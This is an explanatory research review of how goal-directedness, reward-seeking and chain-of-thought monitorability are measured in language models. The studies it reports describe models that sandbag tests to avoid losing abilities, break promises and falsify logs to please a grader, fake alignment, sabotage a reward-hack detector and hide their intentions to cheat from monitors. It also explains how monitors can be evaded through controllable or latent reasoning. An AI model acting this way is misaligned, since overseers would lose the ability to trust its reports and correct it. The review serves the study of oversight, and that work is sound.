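A model that has learned to finish its reasoning within 2,000 tokens may be planning, but its choices concern only the current question. To detect a goal that extends further, an experimenter needs a situation in which a model with such a goal would choose differently from one whose only goal is to complete the current task.

Suppose a model earns points for fixing bugs and can give up a few to write a file of hints. In one version of the experiment, the next model to work on the code receives the file. In the other, a program deletes it when the task ends. The versions are otherwise identical, and the model knows which one it is in. A model that plans only for its own score writes no hints in either version, while one that wants the code to keep improving afterward writes them only if the file will survive. A difference in hint-writing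 between the versions is therefore evidence of a goal that extends beyond the task.

This evidence is good only under three conditions. The model can't be instructed to help its successors, because then the hints would be part of the task. It has to believe what the experimenter tells it about the file. And because writing hints could be a habit, the experimenter has to test whether the model also uses other ways of influencing the future that training is unlikely to have covered. Few published tests come close to meeting all three.

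To tell whether a model pursues a goal, researchers need to know whether it would have chosen differently if it had expected different results. Reading the chain of thought is easier than testing this, but the written reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the action, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A stated intention can also be role-play. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction about scheming machines, and a prompt that reads like the opening of such a story makes them more likely to continue it.

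### How fully a model uses its abilities

A simpler test is whether a model fully pursues a goal that someone gives it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

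Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could reach 17 cm if it fully used its abilities. It actually reaches 16.2 cm, which is 1.2 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement over random picking, so its goal-directedness is 0.6.

The hard part is finding out what the model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the parts separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. The researchers separately asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder with errors of the same size that always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it does as well as this simulated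 builder.

Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when the researchers told it to "really go for it", but still well below what its abilities allowed.

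The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property. But the formula uses only results, so a model that measures every block ten times out of habit could score as well as one that plans. Low scores are also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the models to be brief, which conflicts with careful measurement. The measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect goals that a model has acquired by itself. The results also don't show how training on reasoning affects scores, since Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

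*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behavior with probes of a model's activations. The agent performed well when the researchers changed its surroundings without making the task harder. But goal-like cues unrelated to the task affected its behavior, which is some evidence against a single, firmly held objective.

### Resources and survival

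Researchers could detect some goals by looking for the subgoals that serve them, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for these with 76 tasks in six categories: resisting being turned off, breaking into computers, self-copying, deceiving people, concealing bad behavior and pretending to be aligned. Another language model judged whether each answer showed the behavior being tested. Models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, showed these behaviors more often than models tuned on human preferences. In one case, a model asked to make money tried to copy itself.

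Tuning on human preferences usually involves reinforcement learning too, so this comparison is really between two kinds of reward. The models also came from different companies and differed in size, training text, safety training and ability. Any of these differences could explain the gap. For example, a more capable model may write a more detailed plan, which gives the judge more chances to find something suspicious.

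Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, removed most of these differences by testing one model at 16 points in its training. The developers of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, had released versions from each stage. The model first learned from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning with checkable answers. On the same 76 tasks, the rates were:

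| Stage of training | Answers showing the behavior |
|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
| After preference tuning | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that outcome reward steadily adds such behavior. The first big increase came from preference tuning. The later rise to 46.1% was six more tasks out of 76, well within the margin of error, and the eventual fall was much larger. A version with 32 billion parameters also showed less of the behavior after reinforcement learning (22.4%) than after training on worked examples (35.5%), though Alparslan and colleagues tested no versions between those two stages.

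The rates are rough, because two judging models agreed on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If later versions reasoned for longer before answering, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a plan, which could explain part of the fall.

Many of the prompts also suggest the behavior they test for. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that some skeptics plan to attend, with an instruction to include any steps that people might not immediately notice. In another, the model has a boss who cares only about results and may replace it. Alparslan and colleagues found that three features of the wording, including whether it sounded harmful, explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Wording alone can't explain the change during training, because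 every version of the model received the same prompts, though the versions may have responded to the wording differently. But the wording does weaken the case that a high rate at any one stage reflects a goal of the model's own. The conference prompt includes the model's "ultimate goal", so a deceptive answer would at most show planning within the task.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes scenario tests for mixing self-preservation with other features of the environment, and instead looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. If a model recommended an upgrade when it played the role of the new system but rejected the same upgrade when it played the old one, the merits of the upgrade couldn't explain the difference.

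### When cheating at code spreads

If training on one kind of task can produce broader goals, it should also change behavior on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a change in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used synthetic documents or hints in the prompt to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, chosen because they allowed cheating. One cheat was to make the program exit before any test could fail.

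Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write a program to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials.

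Further training on human preferences with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used tools. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three measures worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on almost every task, but its other misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%.

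Policy gradient theory doesn't directly explain this misbehavior, because the reward applied only to the coding episodes. The misbehavior must have spread through the weights, which the model uses for every task. Training that strengthens cheating can also strengthen whatever the network associates with cheating, and so affect behavior well beyond the rewarded task.

But a model can misbehave on many tasks without having a goal that spans them, just as a bad-tempered person can be rude in many conversations without a plan that connects them. The sabotage of the detection program comes closest to such a plan, since a weaker detector would make later cheating less likely to be caught. Yet a model that had taken on the role of a saboteur would also weaken the program, without expecting to gain anything from it.

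The success of inoculation prompting supports the role-play explanation. The model earned reward by the same cheating with or without the extra sentence permitting it, so if practice at pursuing reward had produced the misbehavior, the sentence should have made little difference. Its effect would make sense if the model learns what kind of character it is from what it does, because in most human writing, someone who cheats against the rules is untrustworthy in other ways, while someone who cheats with permission isn't.

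Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread of misbehavior and tested how it depends on what a model has read. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. They then scored misbehavior from 0 to 1 using ten measures. One measure checks whether the model frames someone when it works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager breaks the rules. The models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

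Jose and Stastny then trained new copies on about 56,000 synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests. These copies spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after reinforcement learning they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the models that had read no such documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the existing association between cheating and misalignment instead of replacing it. When their documents linked cheating with particular ethical positions that the model had no reason to associate with it, the trained models adopted those positions. So associations learned from text can affect what a model learns from its rewards.

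Other attempts to reproduce Anthropic's result have been less clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, but acknowledged that low rates of misbehavior and fairly wide margins of error made their tests of inoculation prompting hard to interpret. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case where cheating didn't spread in this way. The narrower claim that cheating on some tasks leads to new kinds of cheating on others has better support. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "portable proxy optimization".

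### Reasoning about tests and graders

A model that aims for reward needs some idea of where the reward comes from. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They examined versions of o3 from reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the training, which included no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

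Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya analyzed the same run in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario, such as speculation about hidden tests. Metagaming rose on tests of ability as well as alignment. It also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning can't be the only cause. When researchers asked the model directly whether it was in a test or real use, it did not become much better at telling them apart, so training seems mainly to have made it raise the subject more often.

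Policy gradients would produce this result if thoughts about scoring often led to better answers. But an increase in such thoughts doesn't show that they determine what the model does. In a test where the model could lie to a safety review board about its earlier answers, it reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the villainous character that appeared in Anthropic's experiment. This isn't strong evidence against Anthropic's explanation, because o3 rarely succeeded at cheating during this part of its training.

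*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* tests more directly whether a model follows its instructions or the reward. The instructions ask for, say, an odd number, while a hint elsewhere in the prompt indicates that an even number earns reward. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. It did so even when the hint was in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language. A warning that people would review its reasoning didn't completely stop it from following the hint, and in some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

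The result is hard to interpret because the test is so artificial. The model might treat a conspicuous hint about reward as part of the puzzle. The researchers partly addressed this by stating that following the hint would be misaligned, and the late version still sometimes followed it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a better test. They train two copies of a model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. Neither set shows a model acting on the preferences. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. If each uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the belief must be affecting its choices.

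The documents have to include a second party because, as the researchers found in early trials, a model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too and adopt it to be helpful. The researchers use documents instead of instructions because a capable model might take an instruction about the grader as a test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants.

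They measure the effect with a difference in log-odds. If the copies choose a style at rates p₁ and p₂, the gap is

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

This scale gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, where a rate has little room to move.

The researchers first tested the method on models whose aims they had chosen, training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already tended to. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides another model for checking such methods, which exploits known biases in the system that scores it and conceals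 that it does so.

During o3's training, the gap in favor of the grader grew on average across 14 sets of tasks. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. This suggests that later versions weren't simply better at absorbing the documents, because that should have increased all the gaps.

The researchers also tested a choice with more at stake. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without breaking the promise. One set of documents says that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other reverses this. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

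| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, promised not to use the tool, and then used it. The late version had broken its promise at about the same rate before reading the documents, so they hadn't made it less honest. But it rarely broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, gave similar results.

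Training a model to cheat made it more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, a safety organization, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that edits the tests it is supposed to pass. On short programming tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted this version's choice of style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests can't explain these results.

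This is good evidence that beliefs about what earns reward can guide a trained model's choices. The late version of o3 represents its grader, though Turner argued that a network need not represent reward at all. Reward could still have shaped a general habit of doing whatever graders seem to reward, without the model comparing predicted results. The evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

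### Reflexes and longer plans

People disagree about how much of a model's everyday behavior comes from aiming at reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its main example is that Anthropic's Opus models tend to overstate how well a task went. A user can easily get the models to agree that this is unwelcome, but they keep doing it. If they were pursuing the user's approval, or even the approval of a judge that is easy to fool, they should adapt. The behavior looks more like a reflex that was useful in training.

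A researcher who had worked on metagaming replied that the experiments with synthetic documents show models adapting to what they think the grader wants. The critic had already accepted this, and the two positions are compatible because a model may pursue reward flexibly in situations that resemble graded tasks and act on reflex elsewhere. In that case, tests that look like training would overstate how goal-directed the model is in ordinary use.

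The critic also objected to treating metagaming as strange, because any capable model will consider where its input came from, and a contrived scenario is a sign of a test. That could explain why o3 reasoned about tests, but it explains less well why such reasoning became more common during training even though the scenarios stayed the same.

These results don't show why a model seeks reward. It might value a high score for its own sake, or it might be deceptively aligned and seek the score to serve another aim. The synthetic-document experiments can't distinguish the two, because in either case the model would do what it thinks the grader rewards. The discussion of the toy environment concludes that, for the late version of o3, "we can't tell what it is". Researchers would normally look for situations where the model could reveal a hidden aim, but this version responded to almost any question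 about reward with long speculation about what the testers wanted it to think.

One of OpenAI and Apollo's tests fairly closely resembles the experiment with the hint file. The model answers a set of questions after learning that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as developers removing some of its abilities and not deploying it. Its instructions give it no goal that would favor avoiding this consequence. If the model answers badly on purpose, it gives up part of its present score to affect what happens afterward. The late version of o3 deliberately answered badly in 1.7% of samples, and the released model did so in 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the consequences seem to be at least part of the reason, and that the behavior persisted across many variations of the test.

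This is some evidence of concern for what happens after the task. But the increase came after the reinforcement learning aimed at ability, during later stages that included safety training, so rewarding useful thoughts isn't the obvious cause. The model may also have guessed that the real grader wanted a low score, or it may have imitated familiar stories about machines protecting themselves. Researchers could test whether it was guessing what the grader wanted by using two sets of synthetic documents that contain the same information about the grader and differ only in what happens to the model after the test.

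## Measurements of how far the reasoning can be read

Much of the evidence about o3 came from the reasoning it wrote before acting. That evidence is useful only if the written reasoning includes the considerations that determined its answer.

### Why a chain of thought can be incomplete

Outcome reward depends only on the answer, so it doesn't require a chain of thought to be complete or true. If a user asks the problem about squares that differ by 105 and mentions that a friend got four, a model can earn full reward by starting from the friend's answer and writing plausible algebra that leads to it.

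Training can also preserve written reasoning that the model no longer needs. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for deciding loan applications by a rule it had to discover, such as approving Canadians. After training, they made it answer without writing anything first, and it mostly made the same decisions. It had learned to apply the rule in its activations. It normally still wrote out reasoning because that text had accompanied rewarded decisions and the reward did not penalize it.

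The text stays informative because a network can do only a limited amount without it. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. Suppose a problem takes 400 steps, each depending on the one before, and each layer can do one step. A network with 40 layers can do 40 steps before it outputs a token. Step 41 has to start at the bottom layer on the next pass, and the result of step 40 can get there only as a written token. The network therefore needs ten passes and has to write at least nine tokens before the answer.

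*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose 41 authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, so some of its reasoning must pass through text that people can inspect. On easier tasks a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to. The paper also warns that more training on outcome rewards could make the text drift away from readable English. It recommends that developers consider how each design decision affects chains of thought and monitor them while they can, alongside other methods.

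The layer argument shows only that the model has to write something. The nine tokens may still be unclear to a reader, and they may leave out the model's reason for taking on those 400 steps.

### Hints that change the answer

The best-known test of whether models mention what influenced them comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in April 2025 by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave models each multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer or data that seemed to reveal the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. The researchers corrected the results for switches expected by chance.

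Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Both models also mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Copying an answer from a hint takes very little computation, so this doesn't contradict the idea that models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems.

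The researchers then trained a model on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate leveled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six training environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote arguments for the wrong answer instead.

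Some researchers think this test is too strict. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who point out that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Similarly, a person who hears that the answer is four may look for a method that gives four and accurately write down the method they used, without saying why they chose it.

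METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, changed the test in another way in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It used hints that revealed the answer only after a calculation too long for the model to do in its activations, and the models nearly always showed in writing that they were using the hint. This supports Korbak and colleagues' argument about necessity. It also means that the low rates in Anthropic's test mostly apply to influences simple enough to affect the answer without any written reasoning. Unfortunately, a motive can be that simple, since the thought "this will score well" takes no calculation, although a plan for acting on it might.

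### What a monitor can detect

An overseer may not need a complete account of the model's reasoning. It may be enough to detect particular things, such as whether the model cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* takes this approach. A second model, the monitor, reads what the first one produced and predicts whether its behavior has a certain property. The underlying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores the result as

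score = (share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases correctly cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and wrongly flags 10% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores zero, because it also flags all the honest work.

By this measure, most frontier models of late 2025 could be monitored fairly easily, but far from perfectly. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using did not noticeably lower the scores. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the model's reasoning about them raised the scores.

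OpenAI's researchers also found a trade-off between legibility and cost. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and the smaller model is easier to monitor. However, it also needs more computation, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

More text doesn't always help the monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The monitor may have accepted plausible excuses in the reasoning for actions it should have flagged. Related models may also share blind spots. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain why the miss rate rose, so we can't tell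 how general the result is.

### When training grades the text

Developers can reward or penalize the reasoning text itself as well as the results, most obviously to discourage a model from planning to cheat. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). While training on programming tasks, their reasoning model had learned to cheat on the tests, and it often wrote that it was about to do so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. When the researchers penalized stated intentions to cheat, those statements largely disappeared from the reasoning, but much of the cheating continued.

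This result is unsurprising given how policy gradients work. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a task, cheating raises its pass rate from 30% to 90%, and the developers subtract 1 whenever the text shows an intention to cheat. Honest work then earns 0.3 on average and openly planned cheating earns −0.1, so training discourages open planning. But cheating without a stated intention still earns 0.9, so if the model ever does it, training will make it more common. This would happen whether the model was deliberately hiding its intention or just had a habit of cheating without mentioning it.

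A researcher ran similar experiments on expense claims, giving a model more reward for larger claims and penalizing it for openly planning to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims while writing innocent reasoning, and it kept inflating them when the researcher deleted the reasoning entirely. The misconduct was simple enough to need no plan, so the text wasn't hiding one. The researcher hadn't managed to produce misconduct that both needed written planning and got past the monitor. This is an informal report of a few attempts, but it fits METR's finding about complicated hints.

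Grading a model's written reasoning doesn't always make it less informative. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes predicting the effect before training by comparing what the reward for the reasoning encourages with what the reward for the output requires. In one test task, a model must track a series of coin flips and report the final state. Rewarding reasoning that follows the coin also helps the model get the answer right, so the reasoning should become more useful to a monitor. Penalizing any mention of the coin discourages reasoning that the task needs, so monitoring should get harder. Rewarding something irrelevant to the task should make little difference. The predictions held in this task and in one about inserting flaws into code, but real training combines many rewards, and it is harder to judge in advance how they relate.

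Companies can also grade the reasoning text by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened during reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. An outside reviewer largely accepted this in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judging that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

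A length penalty, like the one De Sabbata and colleagues used, also puts training pressure on the reasoning text, and researchers disagree about its likely effect. It should remove reasoning that does nothing, such as the leftover text in the loan experiment. But it also rewards a model for fitting more meaning into fewer words, which could make the reasoning harder to follow. Some researchers would rather let models ramble, because a model that has learned to choose its words carefully might come to choose them for their effect on a reader. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports restoring some legibility in three models that had lost it, so the damage from training isn't necessarily permanent.

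### Two abilities that would make monitoring harder

To do something that its chain of thought doesn't reveal, a model needs at least one of two abilities. The first is chain-of-thought controllability, the ability to change properties of its reasoning text on purpose. A model with high controllability could keep certain content out of the text. The second is no-chain-of-thought capability, the ability to solve problems when it has to answer immediately. A model with strong capability of this kind could do without the text. Researchers measure these abilities because they are easier to test than monitorability in realistic situations where a model has an incentive to misbehave, but a model that has these abilities won't necessarily use them.

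Researchers usually test controllability by giving a model instructions about its reasoning and checking whether it follows them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, introduced more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a standard question with an instruction, such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. Among the 13 reasoning models tested, the current frontier models complied 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a year old by then and presumably didn't count as current. The same models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

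The models understood the task but still failed. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it anyway, wrote in its reasoning that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Rewards in training seem to have reinforced a habit of writing in a way that led to right answers, and the model kept writing that way even after writing that it shouldn't. Telling models that they were being monitored raised compliance by at most four percentage points.

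Reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten in the one training run that the researchers followed closely. They tested versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, from that run, which rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Across models, compliance also fell as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI concluded that controllability probably wasn't yet a major risk to monitoring, but admitted that nobody knew why it was so low or whether it would stay low.

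Eight months later, OpenAI published a less comforting study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. According to Инк, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that controllability on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

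The two findings are compatible because "reinforcement learning" covers very different kinds of training. The March run used a model with 7 billion parameters and rewarded only mathematics. No training question asked for reasoning in lowercase, so training could erode the model's ability to follow such an instruction without reducing its reward. Training for a commercial model also has to reward following instructions, often long and complicated ones, and this skill may carry over to instructions about the reasoning. Little is known about which training has which effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reviews research showing that abilities learned from checkable mathematics carry over unevenly to other fields, so a result from a mathematics run may not hold elsewhere.

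Chain length probably explains part of the March result too. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of obeying an instruction in each sentence, independent of the others. It will obey throughout a chain of 10 sentences about 90% of the time, but throughout a chain of 300 only about 5% of the time. Training on mathematics tends to make chains longer, so the score could fall steeply even if the model controlled each sentence as well as before. This is a reason to compare models at a fixed length, as the figures for GPT-6 Astra do.

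Model-generated data is text that earlier models wrote and later models train on. It might raise controllability because it exposes the new model to a great deal of machine reasoning as text, which the model can learn to write in different styles, just as it learns to write sonnets. This would also explain why the OLMo run didn't show the effect, since a model that learns only from its own rewarded attempts doesn't see that variety. As The Decoder pointed out, the March study didn't test whether fine-tuning or targeted reinforcement learning could raise controllability, so it didn't show that the low scores were a fixed feature of reasoning models.

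High controllability makes a model's written reasoning weaker evidence, but how much weaker is unclear. Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. Obeying a request for lowercase letters may have little to do with concealing a plan. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but still concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

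### What pretraining and architecture add

The November study attributes improvements in no-chain-of-thought capability mainly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in architecture. Developers track progress in pretraining with perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better.

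Models with lower perplexity tend to be better at answering without written reasoning. This makes sense because people often leave out their working. A text might pose the problem about 105 and give the answer in the next sentence. To predict the word "four", a model has to work out the answer or remember it without writing any steps first, so getting better at predicting such passages means getting better at solving problems silently.

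In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) worries that lower perplexity consistently goes with lower monitorability, and argues that every frontier company should publish its own figures, as OpenAI has. Developers are unlikely to stop lowering perplexity, because doing so makes models better at nearly everything. Leaving the chain of thought alone during reinforcement learning avoids the pressure on monitorability from penalizing the text, but not the pressure from lowering perplexity.

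In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measured how well models solve mathematics problems without writing anything first. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes, and that this time had been doubling roughly every nine months. Arithmetic is a favorable case, and a plan to mislead an overseer over several days would probably take much more reasoning. But a model that can do the equivalent of a few minutes of reasoning without writing it down can easily consider who will grade its answer.

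### Reasoning that never becomes text

The argument that hard problems force reasoning into text depends on every token passing through a fixed number of layers. Some designers have removed this limit. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can go through the same layers many times before it produces a token.

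Huginn has three parts. Two layers turn the text so far into a set of internal values, e. A block of four layers then updates a hidden state, s, again and again, and two final layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token:

s₁ = R(e, s₀), s₂ = R(e, s₁), …, sₖ = R(e, sₖ₋₁)

R is the repeated block, and s₀ is random noise. During training, the researchers varied the number of repetitions k, averaging about 32, so that the model would learn to use however many it got. At 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, counting repeats.

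More repetitions improved Huginn's results on reasoning tests, in some cases greatly. The system can also stop early when another repetition hardly changes the predicted probabilities, so it can spend more computation on hard tokens than easy ones. The researchers wrote this stopping rule rather than training the model to decide when to stop. In plots of the hidden states, most settled toward a fixed value, but the states for some tokens, such as important numbers, moved in loops.

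Repeating layers removes much of the guarantee that the layer limit gave an inspector. The imaginary problem with 400 dependent steps needed ten passes through a 40-layer network, so the network had to write at least nine tokens before the answer. With 132 layers' worth of computation in each pass, four passes are enough, and only three tokens are needed before the answer. With more repetitions, the network could write none. A token from a vocabulary of 65,000 carries at most about 16 bits, and people can read it. Huginn's hidden state for each token, which passes from one repetition to the next, consists of 5,280 numbers rather than words. At 16 bits per number, it takes up more than 84,000 bits.

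For some time this was mainly a concern about research models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* now reports that OpenAI has changed its architecture so that its models can compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make them more capable and may make their reasoning sparser. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model of this kind. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI has denied that recurrent depth caused Astra's lower monitorability, but OpenAI's November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Both could be true if looping improved Astra's ability to reason without a chain of thought, while something else, such as its greater controllability, did more to lower its monitorability scores. Outsiders can't check this because they would need two versions of the model that differ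 only in architecture.

### Reading activations

If reasoning moves out of the text, an inspector can try to read the activations instead. Bush and colleagues did this with probes in a small network that plays Sokoban. This is harder in a language model because nobody can list in advance everything the model might represent.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made one of the most detailed attempts to read a model's reasoning. They decomposed the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognizable concept, and traced how features influenced one another on particular prompts. To check their account, they suppressed or added features and tested whether the output changed as expected. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature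 for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

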